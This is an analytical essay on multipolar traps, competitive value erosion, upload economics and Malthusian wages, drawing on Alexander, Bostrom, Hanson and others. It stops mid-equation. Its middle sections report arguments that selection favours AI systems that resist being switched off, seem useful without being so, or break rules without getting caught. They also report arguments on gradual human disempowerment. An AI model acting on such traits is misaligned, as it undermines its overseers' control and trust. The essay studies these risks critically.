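# Multipolar traps, value erosion and the race for cosmic resources

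## What a multipolar trap is and how competition can change values

A multipolar trap is a situation in which many independent agents, each responding to competition, bring about an outcome that almost none of them wants. The agents may be people, firms, states or, in more speculative writing, software minds. "Multipolar" means that power is divided among several agents, so none of them can make all the others stop. Overfishing and arms races are familiar examples.

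Philosophers and futurists are interested in such traps because competition can change a population's values as well as waste money. Suppose that agents who give up leisure, art or kindness for the sake of growth multiply a little faster than agents who keep them. The growth-seekers may eventually make up nearly the whole population. Some writers see this as a threat to humanity's entire future, and they also worry that rival space colonists might use up matter and energy in a race to claim them. Other writers think that agreements or strong defences would be enough to prevent this, that values would mostly survive, or that competition should be allowed to continue.

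### The trap

The term "multipolar trap" comes from the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), he imagines a lake with a thousand identical fish farms, each with a different owner. In clean water, a farm earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so when all thousand pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If every owner runs one, each earns $700.

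The table gives one owner's monthly profit, depending on how many of the other 999 farms pollute.

| Other farms polluting | Profit with filter on | Profit with filter off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $700 | $999 |
| 299 | $401 | $700 |
| 600 | $100 | $399 |
| 999 | −$299 | $0 |

In every row, the owner earns $299 more with the filter off, because that saves $300 and adds only $1 to the owner's own losses. The other 999 owners also lose $1 each, so every filter turned off leaves the thousand owners $700 poorer in total. Once 300 farms pollute, each polluter earns $700, the same as when every filter was running. If more farms pollute, even the polluters are worse off than if nobody had started. Still, no single owner gains by turning a filter back on.

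This is a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players. In the original, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both serve less time if both stay silent than if both betray. A promise to cooperate does not solve the problem. In Alexander's example, the owners sign a pact to use filters, but one stays out. He earns $999 while the signatories earn $699, and slowly they begin to copy him. To keep the pact intact, somebody would have to make polluting cost each owner more than the $299 it brings in.

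Alexander uses the term "multipolar trap" loosely, and one of his cases has a different structure. In an imaginary country, tradition requires all citizens to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and to kill anyone who refuses or who fails to enforce the rule. Everyone hates the system but obeys. If all the citizens stopped at once, no one would gain by starting again, so a trusted signal to stop would be enough to end the system. The fish farmers, however, need continuing enforcement, which is much harder to get.

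Hardin (1968) described an earlier version of the idea in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, using the example of a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from it and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so each herdsman keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin thought the arrangement might work well enough for centuries, as long as tribal wars, poaching and disease kept the numbers of people and cattle below what the land could support, but that ruin would begin once society became stable.

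Alexander's claim is broader than Hardin's example of herdsmen overusing a shared resource, since it covers anything people care about. The slide deck *Metaphysical Demons in Organizational Theory* reproduces his general rule that when rivals compete for one thing and can sacrifice some other value to get more of it, those who do so prosper and the rest die out. In the end, everyone has about the same relative standing as before but is worse off in absolute terms.

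States are caught in a trap of this kind. Allan Dafoe (2022), a political scientist and the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes great powers as living under anarchy, with no higher authority to make and enforce laws. Each arms for its own security, which makes the others feel less safe. Dafoe counts the world's military spending, about $2 trillion a year, among the costs of anarchy.

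A single owner of all thousand fish farms would have no dilemma, because filters everywhere would bring in $700,000 a month and no filters would bring in nothing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the equivalent on a world scale a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify, and Bostrom even counts a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, but Bostrom says a singleton could be good, bad or neutral.

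### Three processes that are easy to confuse

Competition has led the fish farmers to a bad outcome without changing their values. They still want a clean lake, and would have one within months if they had an enforceable rule.

Competition can also stop agents from acting on values they still hold. Alexander's example is a garment maker who would like to pay his workers more but cannot, because rivals would undercut his prices and bankrupt him. Dafoe (2020) argues in *AI Governance* that, just as developers in a race cut corners on safety, decision makers have a reason to sacrifice any human value that trades off against competitive performance. He suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. This pressure exists only where acting on a value puts an agent at a competitive disadvantage. If buyers pay extra for a safe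 car, for example, safety becomes an advantage. Even when a value is sacrificed, the loss is recoverable for a time, because the garment maker still wants to raise wages and can do so if the pressure lifts.

In the remaining process, agents with other values replace the existing ones, so the values of a population can change without anyone changing their mind. The generous garment makers close, firms whose owners never cared about wages expand, and after fifty years the typical owner has different values. Biologists call this selection, the change in a population that occurs when some types grow or survive better than others.

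Replacement is the hardest of these changes to undo. Guive Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that even if a chance comes later to halt competition and choose a direction, competition will already have changed what the choosers want. A truce among fish farmers restores the lake, but the surviving garment makers would not pay more even after a truce, because they don't want to.

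The same pressure can suppress values in one place and replace them in another. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Dafoe says that a group with an advantage eventually either forces the others to adopt its ways or takes over their resources. Suppression can also turn into replacement over time. A firm that has ignored its founder's scruples for thirty years will probably have hired managers who never shared them.

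### How fast a small disadvantage adds up

One type of agent can replace another with only a small advantage in fitness, meaning the rate at which a type multiplies relative to its rivals in a given environment. For example, type A might spend a little of its income on things it enjoys for their own sake, while type B puts everything into growth. Type A starts with 99% of the population but grows 1% slower per generation.

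The ratio of A to B starts at 99 to 1 and shrinks by 1% each generation, so after t generations it is 99 × 0.99^t. The two types are equally common when 0.99^t = 1/99, which gives t = ln 99 / −ln 0.99 = 4.595 / 0.01005, or about 460 generations. For A to drop to 1%, the ratio must fall by another factor of 99, to 1 to 99, so this takes twice as long in total, or about 920 generations.

The change would be hard to notice for a long time. Type A still has 97% of the population after 100 generations and 91% after 230. Then it loses most of its share, falling to 9% by generation 690. If type B started at one in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred, it would need about 920 generations to reach half the population, which is only twice as long.

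Whether this is alarming depends on the length of a generation. At 25 years each, the 460 generations before type A loses its majority would take 11,500 years, and much could change in that time. A 10% disadvantage would shorten this to about 1,100 years. Bostrom (2004) suggests in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a population of uploads, which are minds run as software after a brain has been scanned, could double in days or less. If a generation lasted one day, the 460 generations would take about fifteen months.

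The calculation rests on strong assumptions: offspring resemble their parents in the relevant trait, the disadvantage stays the same for hundreds of generations, and nobody intervenes. It also tracks each type's share of the population, not its numbers. If type A grows by 1% a generation and type B by 2%, then after 920 generations type A makes up only about 1% of the total, even though it is more than nine thousand times as numerous as when it began. Type A's numbers fall along with its share only when the two types compete for something that has run out, such as land.

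### The spread of farming

Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming, in which the scarce resource was land. Farming yielded more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people. When their growing populations came into conflict with foragers over territory, the farmers tended to win. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, and after thousands of years nearly everyone in the world lived by farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they displaced. Stone-age people had no way to decide together whether this should happen, and Assadi thinks most of them would probably not have chosen it.

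Jared Diamond (1987) made the case against farming famous well before this in *The Worst Mistake In The History Of The Human Race*, which called the adoption of farming in many ways a catastrophe from which humanity has never recovered. Assadi replies that adopting farming was not really a mistake, because no one chose it.

The evidence that farmers displaced foragers looks fairly secure. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a post on a history blog, likewise describes farmers spreading out and displacing societies of lower population density, often violently, in a process that was not quite complete when the industrial revolution began. It is less certain that competition explains the displacement. Assadi cites a 1991 paper in *Nature* by Robert Sokal and colleagues on genetic patterns in Europe, and claims only that his account is "at least a plausible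 interpretation" of results like theirs. Genes can show that farming peoples moved and had descendants, but they are weak evidence of why farmers displaced the foragers, and Europe is only one of several regions where farming spread.

Assadi cites two reviews, by Lambert and by Larsen, for the claim about health. Nutrition is only one part of how well people live, though. Equitable Growth's *Agriculture the Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race?* describes more inequality and domination after the change but "cannot judge" whether life as a whole got better or worse, because it is not at all clear that foragers suffered less murder, kidnapping and enslavement.

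The case supports the claim that a way of life can spread across the world because it holds territory better, even if it feeds people worse. It is weaker evidence about values. A forager who took up farming to keep his land may have cared about the same things as before, which would make him an example of suppression, while his neighbours who died out were examples of replacement. Nobody knows how common each was.

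### Why a slow loss can count as an existential catastrophe

Industry later transformed farming societies, and Assadi himself observes that most people alive today are wealthy, long-lived and literate compared with nearly everyone who came before. However bad the move to farming was for early farmers, it did not make human life permanently worse. The writers who worry about competition fear a permanent loss.

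Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave dangers on that scale their standard name, existential risks, and defined them as those that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A risk can meet the second condition without anyone dying early. In his later paper *Existential Risk*, Bostrom refers to life's potential for "desirable future development". The word "desirable" matters because a civilisation might keep growing in numbers, wealth and technical skill while losing everything that made its growth worth wanting. In his 2004 paper, he describes such a world as ending "not with a bang but a whimper", though he does not predict this outcome.

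Dafoe uses the term "value erosion" for a lasting, drastic loss, caused by competition, of what is worth having in the future. He imagines competition spreading countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that lock in bad values. Assadi uses a deliberately neutral term, "evolutionary future", for any future that competition drives in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a future might turn out well. Assadi thinks preventing one would take a world government, strong coordination among many powers or a strong advantage for defenders.

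To count as an existential catastrophe, an evolutionary future would have to be both permanent and drastically worse than the alternatives. Assadi sees two ways it could become permanent. Technology might stop advancing, and the most competitive practices at that point could then stay dominant indefinitely. Or competition might change what agents want, so that none of them would want to reverse the outcome.

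His argument for "drastically" starts from the enormous range of possible futures, in which the best could be many times better than the good. Fitness and moral worth are different properties, and it would be surprising if they matched perfectly. A future that competition selects for its fitness could therefore be far worse than the best one available, even if the people in it were reasonably content.

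*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe is far too strict, since it excludes a disaster that caused suffering across the planet if humanity recovered from it. For slow losses, the definition may be too loose. The better one imagines the best future to be, the more of the ordinary good futures count as catastrophes by comparison. Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be. Someone who believes the best futures are only modestly better than the merely good ones could accept everything above about selection and still deny that the loss would be existential.

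## The case that uncontrolled competition erodes what people value

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom describes how competition could produce a future with nobody in it while wealth and technology kept growing. Even someone who thinks the best futures are only modestly better than the good ones would call that a catastrophe.

He wrote against what he calls the Panglossian view, named after the relentless optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. People who hold it note that evolution started with simple replicators and produced minds and language, and that technology has lengthened lives and raised incomes in the past few centuries. They conclude that evolution, whether biological, cultural or technological, will keep moving in good directions.

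Bostrom objects that the record may owe a lot to luck, and that humans are badly placed to tell. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life begins, it dies out before any creature can wonder about its origins. All the creatures who do wonder live on the other 0.1% and look back on a long run of success. Humans would therefore see the same broad record whether such success was nearly certain or extremely rare. Bostrom also objects that even if evolution was bound to produce intelligent life, it might not go on favouring what intelligent life cares about. He spends most of the paper on this second objection.

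### Two bad futures that would look like progress

In Bostrom's "mindless outsourcers" scenario, engineers learn to separate an upload's mental abilities into modules and to connect modules from different minds. An upload might first rent a module to do its accounts, then one for language, and eventually hand its personal decisions to a module that reads its goals and manages its assets. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so standard modules spread. Some uploads still prefer to do everything themselves, but they are less efficient and fall behind their competitors.

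The resulting economy might contain no conscious beings. Bostrom compares its inhabitants to companies and states, which are complex and powerful but, most people assume, feel nothing. People value companies and states for what they do for humans. A world containing only such entities could be enormously rich but have nobody to benefit from its wealth. Bostrom thinks a conscious upload matters as much as a conscious person, so his objection is not that machines would replace biological humans.

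This scenario depends on human-like minds being an inefficient way to combine mental abilities. Bostrom admits that a mathematics module might have to fit a language module so closely that the most efficient arrangement is a whole mind of roughly human size, but he sees no strong reason to count on it. The scenario also depends on the efficient arrangements lacking consciousness, and nobody has a theory of consciousness good enough to settle whether they would.

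In his other scenario, "all work and no fun", agents are still conscious, but the fittest spend their whole lives on repetitive work that improves the eighth decimal of some measure of output. They have no time for love, jokes, sport or art. The crucial premise is that enjoyment uses more of an agent's resources than it brings in.

Evolution gave people their taste for these things, but Bostrom argues that human tastes no longer fit our circumstances. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and very few men do. People's habits today are therefore poor evidence of what would survive a long period of selection, especially if fast copying also pushed incomes down to subsistence.

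### Whether art and play could survive as display

Evolutionary theorists can explain much apparently useless behaviour as display. Only a fit peacock can carry the burden of a huge tail, so the tail is a reliable sign of fitness to peahens. If poems and parties serve a similar purpose, they might survive the pressure for efficiency.

Bostrom has several doubts about this. Many natural displays serve to attract mates, and uploads that copy themselves don't need mates. Advanced agents might also have less wasteful ways to prove their qualities. Professional lenders already rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches, and an auditor able to inspect a mind directly could certify its abilities without needing a display such as a poem. Display could also survive in forms not worth having, like the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, where rival chiefs publicly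 destroyed vast amounts of wealth.

None of this proves that art would vanish, and Bostrom agrees that its survival is hard to rule out. But its survival would depend on facts about future signalling that nobody knows yet.

### Losing share without dying out

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for agents that keep consciousness and activities they enjoy for their own sake. Rivals could outcompete them by taking all their resources. Or eudaemonic agents could keep everything they own, and even grow in number, while faster-growing rivals came to control nearly all the world's wealth.

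He regards the second outcome as a disaster too, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives. This judgement is about lost opportunity, so someone who mainly wants existing people and their descendants to live well might be fairly content with the outcome.

Eudaemonic agents can also gain while their share of resources falls. Bostrom notes that property-owning robots without feelings could make this happen by increasing total resources. If the total grew twentyfold while the eudaemonic share fell from 100% to 10%, eudaemonic agents would have twice as much as before. They would be worse off only if the robots took resources that eudaemonic agents already had or would otherwise have acquired.

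### Why a free market might not protect them

An economist might question whether intervention is needed. People who value art and leisure can pay for them, and governments do not usually tax investment to encourage people to enjoy their money now. If eudaemonic agents care about their way of life, they may set aside enough to preserve it.

Bostrom's first worry about this answer is that property rights may fail. Powerful rivals could seize eudaemonic agents' property through a coup or a long series of small thefts, or could persuade governments to write unfair laws. Eudaemonic agents could steal as well, but he expects the more productive side to gain on balance. Even perfect enforcement protects only what somebody already owns, not the unclaimed matter and energy of space.

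Values may also drift. Suppose 1% of eudaemonic agents lose their taste for eudaemonic life in each generation and nobody ever regains it. After 69 generations their share of the population would fall by about half, even if both types multiplied equally fast. Their share would hold steady only if as many agents converted the other way. Uploads might keep backups of themselves and appoint trusted overseers to reverse changes they would not have approved of. Bostrom suggests something like this, but he doubts that anyone could predict every effect of learning and enhancement.

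The remaining problem is free riding. If a million people each valued the survival of eudaemonic life at $10, a $1 million fund that secured it would give them $10 million in value. But if each dollar buys a millionth of the benefit, a person who gives $1 gets back only a thousandth of a cent in value. Everyone might sincerely want the fund to exist and still spend their money on something else.

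A eudaemonic community that expects a harder-working rival to overrun it may cut back on art and leisure early to keep up. Changes that would take selection many generations could then start almost immediately. The community's members keep their values for a while but stop acting on them, which is as much a loss as if someone had forced them to stop.

Bostrom says there is no strong reason to assume either that these futures are the default course or that they are not. Even a general war over resources might leave some eudaemonic agents alive, because they could join the winning alliance. He argues that if the default is bad, only a singleton could prevent it, and that nobody knows enough to be confident that the default is good.

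### From some values to every value

The rule in Alexander's 2014 essay is broader because it covers every value that competitors can trade for success. *Notes From Moloch*, a set of notes on the essay, quotes him as saying that once every competitor has sacrificed the value, it is "gone forever".

In this version, competition can select practices or the people who use them. Garment makers may copy a rival's low wages, or those that pay more may go bankrupt. The argument depends mostly on extending the claim from some values to every value. That extension holds only if each value puts its holders at a competitive disadvantage, somebody finds a way to trade it away, and rivalry is fierce enough to punish everyone who refuses. Car safety is an exception where buyers pay extra for it, because it then helps carmakers compete.

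"Gone forever" also overstates the loss in Alexander's own fish farm example, where enforcement would make the lake clean again. A loss becomes permanent only when those who want the value back have disappeared or lost the power to act.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that niceness could win if they were only 95% selfish. In the fish farm example, running a filter costs an owner $299 after his own $1 saving and brings the other 999 owners $1 each. An owner who values a dollar of somebody else's income at 5 cents counts their gain as about $50, too little to make him run the filter. At 30 cents, he counts it as $299.70 and runs it. With 6,000 farms and the same costs, 5 cents would be enough.

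So a little kindness can end some traps without enforcement, particularly where an action helps many people. But a selfish owner on the same lake still earns $300 a month more than his kind neighbours, because he saves the cost of a filter and his waste harms everyone equally. If profits determine who expands, the kind owners may gradually disappear.

### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies this reasoning to AI systems. He starts from three conditions for natural selection, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

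- Individuals differ in their traits (variation).
- Later versions tend to resemble earlier ones (retention).
- Different variants spread at different rates (differential fitness).

The conditions don't mention genes or reproduction, so they can also apply to products such as web browsers, an example Hendrycks gives. Developers revise browsers from one version to the next, and browsers gain or lose users. Internet Explorer lost out to Chrome, and Microsoft now builds its browser on the technology underlying Chrome. AI systems meet the conditions too, because they differ in their goals and abilities, developers reuse the designs and data of earlier systems, and users adopt some more widely than others.

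Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, a general description of how the average level of a trait changes between generations:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is an individual's level of the trait, w is its number of successors, and a bar marks an average. Cov is covariance, which is negative if individuals with more of the trait have fewer successors. E is an average over all individuals, and the Δz inside it is the difference in trait level between an individual's successors and the individual. The first term measures selection, and the second measures changes during copying.

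Suppose half of AI agents follow a strict rule against breaking the law (z = 1) and half don't (z = 0). Developers make one copy of each law-abiding agent and an average of 1.1 copies of each other agent. Then w̄ is 1.05 and the covariance is −0.025, so the selection term is about −0.024. The law-abiding share falls from 50% to 47.6% in one generation. But if developers restore the rule in one out of every 22 copies that lack it, the second term cancels the first and the share stays at 50%.

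Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, but they don't determine which traits will spread or whether people can correct the trend. Hendrycks's conclusion also depends on his views that selfish AI systems will usually be fitter and that competition will stop people from correcting the trend.

He supports the first premise by comparing an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second has more options, so it should sometimes do better and never do worse. Similarly, an AI that is hard to switch off tends to outlast one that is easy to switch off. An AI that only seems useful may spread just as well as one that is.

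For the second, Hendrycks expects firms to drop careful checks once months or years have passed without an error, because checks take time and rivals skip them. He also points out that engineers could inspect the explicit rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Later systems learned for themselves and became far more capable but much harder to understand. This is decent evidence that developers will trade transparency for performance, but not that the systems have become selfish.

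Hendrycks's broad definition of "selfish" is also a problem. It covers behaviour that helps an agent spread, often at others' expense, with or without intent. An AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, applies the term even to an AI that helps people build smarter but less interpretable systems. This makes it easy to believe that selfish AI will spread, but much of that AI will be ordinary, useful software. The fitness advantage is less certain in the frightening cases, which involve deception and the pursuit of power, because customers and courts can punish the deception they discover.

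Hendrycks doubts that AI systems would evolve to be kind to people, even though humans and many animals help one another. Favours make sense between partners who can repay them, and humans may eventually have little to offer. Kinship would lead AI systems to favour each other. Competition between groups wouldn't favour kindness to people if all-AI groups did better than groups that included humans. He allows that very intelligent systems might discover moral truths, but those truths would also have to be good for humans, and the systems would have to act on them.

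### Firms that no longer need people

An economy could also come to harm people without any AI system becoming selfish. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines software whose advice is better than managers' own judgment. Companies that let it make decisions outcompete the others, which then have to do the same. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. People enjoy very cheap goods for a time, so governments find it hard to show that anyone has been harmed. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need but machines don't.

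Critch then changes the details so that engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate instead of falling behind, but the result is the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. He calls such processes "robust" and "agent-agnostic", meaning they continue even if different agents carry out the steps. Shutting down one company would not help much if another could take its place.

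In this story, competition selects firms and methods of production. It works only if the companies can supply each other without human workers or customers, and if they pursue production at the expense of their owners. The second assumption is open to challenge, because a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could automate just as fully and trade just as quickly. It would have no obvious reason to destroy the air its shareholders breathe.

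Critch assumes that the companies' real objectives are opaque by-products of training, so his story includes a failure to make AI do what its owners want. Competition could still do some damage without that failure. A company's pollution might harm everyone while its own shareholders bore only a small part of the harm, as on the lake. Shareholders who spent their profits would also grow poorer relative to those who reinvested everything, which is Bostrom's worry about losing share.

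### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if each AI system did what its user asked. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do now partly because people can vote, strike and boycott companies. A less visible reason matters more in the paper's account, which is that these institutions can't function without people.

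Companies need people both to make things and to buy them. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has often given rulers a reason to educate people and grant them rights. Ideologies have needed living followers, so groups that adopted very destructive ideas tended to fail, and the ideas died with them.

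AI could remove each of these needs. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose to firms that didn't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Ideas could spread because AI systems could easily reproduce them. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users wrote about it, their writing became training data, and later models from other companies could take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

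In this account, selection acts on firms, states and cultural practices, and it needs no uploads or rogue machines. The key premise is that institutions serve people largely because they depend on people. Pensioners are a possible counterexample, since most do no paid work yet keep their incomes and vote in large numbers. Laws and habits may therefore be able to protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners have working relatives, and they live in states that depend on workers who expect to retire. Nobody has seen whether those protections last when hardly anyone works.

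Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence over the economy, from the more severe absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food or energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a version of absolute disempowerment in which AI takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. Much of its proposed remedy is to meet those needs some other way. Public payments could do that, at least while states were willing to make them, but the recipients might still have little say over the economy's direction.

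Kulveit and colleagues argue that it is harder for people to stop this through politics because the institutions affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and persuasion, which weakens the governments and public attitudes that might have restrained them. This doesn't show that resistance must fail, since people would still have their votes, and for a good while their jobs, when the trouble first became visible.

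*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of *Gradual Disempowerment* and of a related paper by Kasirzadeh, points out that these accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. But mass unemployment could cause unrest or a collapse in consumer spending, and either might cut off the investment that AI development needs. Such a crisis could give people time to change the rules, but if they didn't, firms would have the same reasons to automate once the economy recovered.

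## The case that copyable minds would return to subsistence income

Competition is harshest when everyone earns only enough to survive. Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson argue that the prosperity of the last two centuries is unusual and that minds able to copy themselves could quickly end it.

### Output and population

Income per head is total output divided by population, so it rises only while output grows faster than population. If output grows by 3% a year and population by 1%, income per head grows by about 2% a year and doubles in 35 years. If population grows by 4% instead, income per head falls by about 1% a year and halves in 70 years.

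Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to catch up with gains in production. A better plough raises incomes, better-fed families lose fewer children, and the extra people share the same land until each has no more than before. In a Malthusian condition, population grows until average income falls to bare subsistence. The historian Gregory Clark, as quoted in a critical review by Persson, says the whole world was in this condition before 1800. Hanson (2000) also holds that for most of history, new productive abilities mainly led to more people.

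The historical fit isn't perfect. Angus Maddison estimated that income per head in western Europe rose from $450 in AD 1 to $1,232 in 1820, in 1990 dollars. His early figures are rough, but even if they are right, income grew only about 0.06% a year, too slowly for anyone to notice in a lifetime.

Incomes then rose sharply. DeLong, in *How Much Wealthier Are We Today than Our Counterparts of the Past*, puts average income in the United States at $2,000 in 1800 and $64,000 today. The population grew about sixtyfold in that time, so total output grew nearly two thousandfold. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* accepts Malthus's logic but argues that almost all his premises were slightly wrong. For example, Malthus projected population growth from a period when it was unusually fast. The post predicts that living standards will still be rising when world population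 peaks at about 10.5 billion.

### The "dream time"

Bostrom thinks two limits on population growth explain the exception. People in rich countries want far fewer children than they could support, and humans reproduce slowly, since a couple can have only about one child a year and a newborn takes about 15 years to mature. Selection could eventually weaken the first limit by favouring people who want large families. Uploading would remove the second at once, because a copy is an adult as soon as it is made.

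In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), Hanson calls the present the "dream time", after the Aboriginal term for an age that established a society's values and laws. He argues that wealth has grown so fast that people can live long and comfortably while holding beliefs and values that don't help them survive or have more descendants. His main example is that richer nations have fewer children. He expects our distant descendants to be much better adapted to their world and to live near subsistence, though he thinks they will be basically happy.

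Hanson uses the word "delusions" for both false beliefs and values that don't help people reproduce. Someone who trusts a useless medicine is mistaken, but someone who wants two children instead of nine is not, even if people who want nine leave more descendants. His prediction is only about which values will spread.

### Why growth must slow down

A quantity that grows by 1% a year increases by a factor of about 1.6 × 10^43 in 10,000 years. Settling space would add resources, but because nothing travels faster than light, settlers could hold at most a sphere with a radius of t light years after t years. The sphere's volume grows with t³, so its yearly growth rate is 3/t, which is 1% after 300 years and 0.03% after 10,000. Bostrom makes the same comparison in a note, and adds that an unconstrained population can easily grow exponentially.

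Hanson's version assumes that income doubles every century. In a million years it would multiply by about 10^3000, while our galaxy has about 10^70 atoms. Better designs can get more value from the same matter, so output might keep growing long after people had put every atom to use. But to reach Hanson's figure, each atom would have to produce 10^2930 times the output of today's world economy.

This is a strong argument that income per head can't rise forever. It doesn't show that income must fall, because people would stay rich if population stopped growing when output did. Assadi, who cites Hanson's post, says only that the modern era "may prove" to be an interlude between two Malthusian periods.

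### What copying does to wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is deciding whether to let someone copy her. She might agree if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living.

Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year and one of them is uploaded. Running an upload costs $10,000 a year, and she thinks another $2,000 is enough to live on, so a copy of her would accept any wage above $12,000. While wages are higher than that, a lender can pay for a new copy's hardware and collect repayments from its salary. She and her copies can keep making copies until lawyers earn about $12,000. If cheaper hardware then halves the running cost, the wage can fall to $7,000.

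Hanson argues that income would fall to subsistence even if most uploads refused to copy themselves. A few willing uploads would be enough, as long as there were too many of them to conspire to keep wages high. Human lawyers, for example, would lose their jobs even as the total number of lawyers rose, and a large share of them might be copies of one person.

Copying could lower wages to either of two limits. At the "values limit", wages are so low that almost no capable upload thinks another copy worth making. At the "subsistence limit", any lower wage would leave uploads too unproductive to cover their costs. Few people today would work for subsistence wages, so if values stayed fixed, copying would stop at the values limit. Hanson expects selection to push wages lower, because the uploads willing to work for the least would make the most copies. Lenders would speed this up by looking for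 capable people with unusually low demands, since they would be the most likely to repay.

He doesn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because those who copied themselves recklessly would multiply for a while and then lose out to lineages that invested better. Uploads would keep leisure that made them more productive but lose "frills" that didn't pay for themselves. This is close to Bostrom's "all work and no fun" future, and it explains how wages would fall that far.

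Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) develops this scenario for brain emulations, or uploads, which he calls "ems". In a passage quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib, Hanson predicts that wages would fall to nearly the full cost of the hardware. Talented ems would earn little extra, because copying a brilliant lawyer would cost no more than copying an average one. Employers who now hire few lawyers because they are expensive would hire more. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of about a thousand very able, hard-working people.

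Caplan finds many of the book's claims overconfident, and he calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans over the past few centuries. But he concedes that the model would finally apply if uploading worked and people could copy minds like software.

### Who gains when wages fall

A standard production function shows how wages can collapse while the economy booms. Let output be K^0.4 × L^0.6, where K is capital, such as buildings and machines, and L is the number of workers. In this model, workers receive 60% of output and owners of capital receive 40%.

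If the number of workers grows 1,000-fold while capital stays the same, output rises about 63-fold. Each worker's wage falls to about a sixteenth of its old level, while the owners' income rises 63-fold. If capital also grew 1,000-fold, wages would return to their original level. The prediction therefore requires workers to multiply faster than capital.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies this reasoning to AI that can replace human workers. It argues that many kinds of physical capital may be harder to expand than the hardware that runs such AI. Hanson's 1994 article assumed that people would learn to copy brains before they could write human-level software, but his argument about wages doesn't depend on that order, because copied brains and written software can both multiply quickly.

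Human workers would be worse off than the copies. A copy needs only hardware and power, while a person needs food and housing. If a copy costs $1,000 a year to run, wages could settle at a level that covers that cost but on which a person with no other income would starve.

Hanson answers that people could own capital. If they held shares in many businesses, including those that lent to uploads, their investments could gain more than their wages lost. They could stop working and keep getting richer. But most people's wealth today is their ability to work, and someone with no savings can't buy shares after wages have collapsed. Hanson suggests taxing uploads and copies to compensate the losers, which he prefers to a ban. He admits that this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich if each copy is counted separately, and that governments have often failed to make deals that would benefit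 everyone.

### Why a guaranteed income could go bankrupt

A government might try to protect uploads by promising each a minimum income. Bostrom argues that if it also allowed unlimited copying, the programme would go bankrupt very quickly, even with spectacular economic growth.

Suppose that a million uploads each receive $1,000 a year in a world economy of $100 trillion. The payments cost $1 billion a year at first. If the uploads doubled every week, the payments would equal the output of the entire economy after 17 weeks. If the economy also doubled every month, this would take only about five weeks longer. And if all but one of the original million refused to copy themselves, the remaining one's descendants would need just 20 more weeks to reach the same total.

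Factories couldn't supply new computers at that rate, so a hardware shortage would slow the copying. Even then, the government couldn't keep its promise to everyone who might claim it. It could avoid this by promising a fixed sum to each original upload, to be split among all its copies. Each extra copy would then reduce only its own family's income. The programme would stay solvent, but it would no longer guarantee each copy enough to live on.

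### What human families show

Human fertility offers a partial test of the idea that selection eventually overcomes a preference for small families. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, started from the United Nations' population model. In that model, countries that have already moved from large families to small ones drift towards a long-term average fertility. Collins and Page replaced that assumption with an equation that biologists use for inherited traits:

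change in fertility = (h²/g) × (θ − f)

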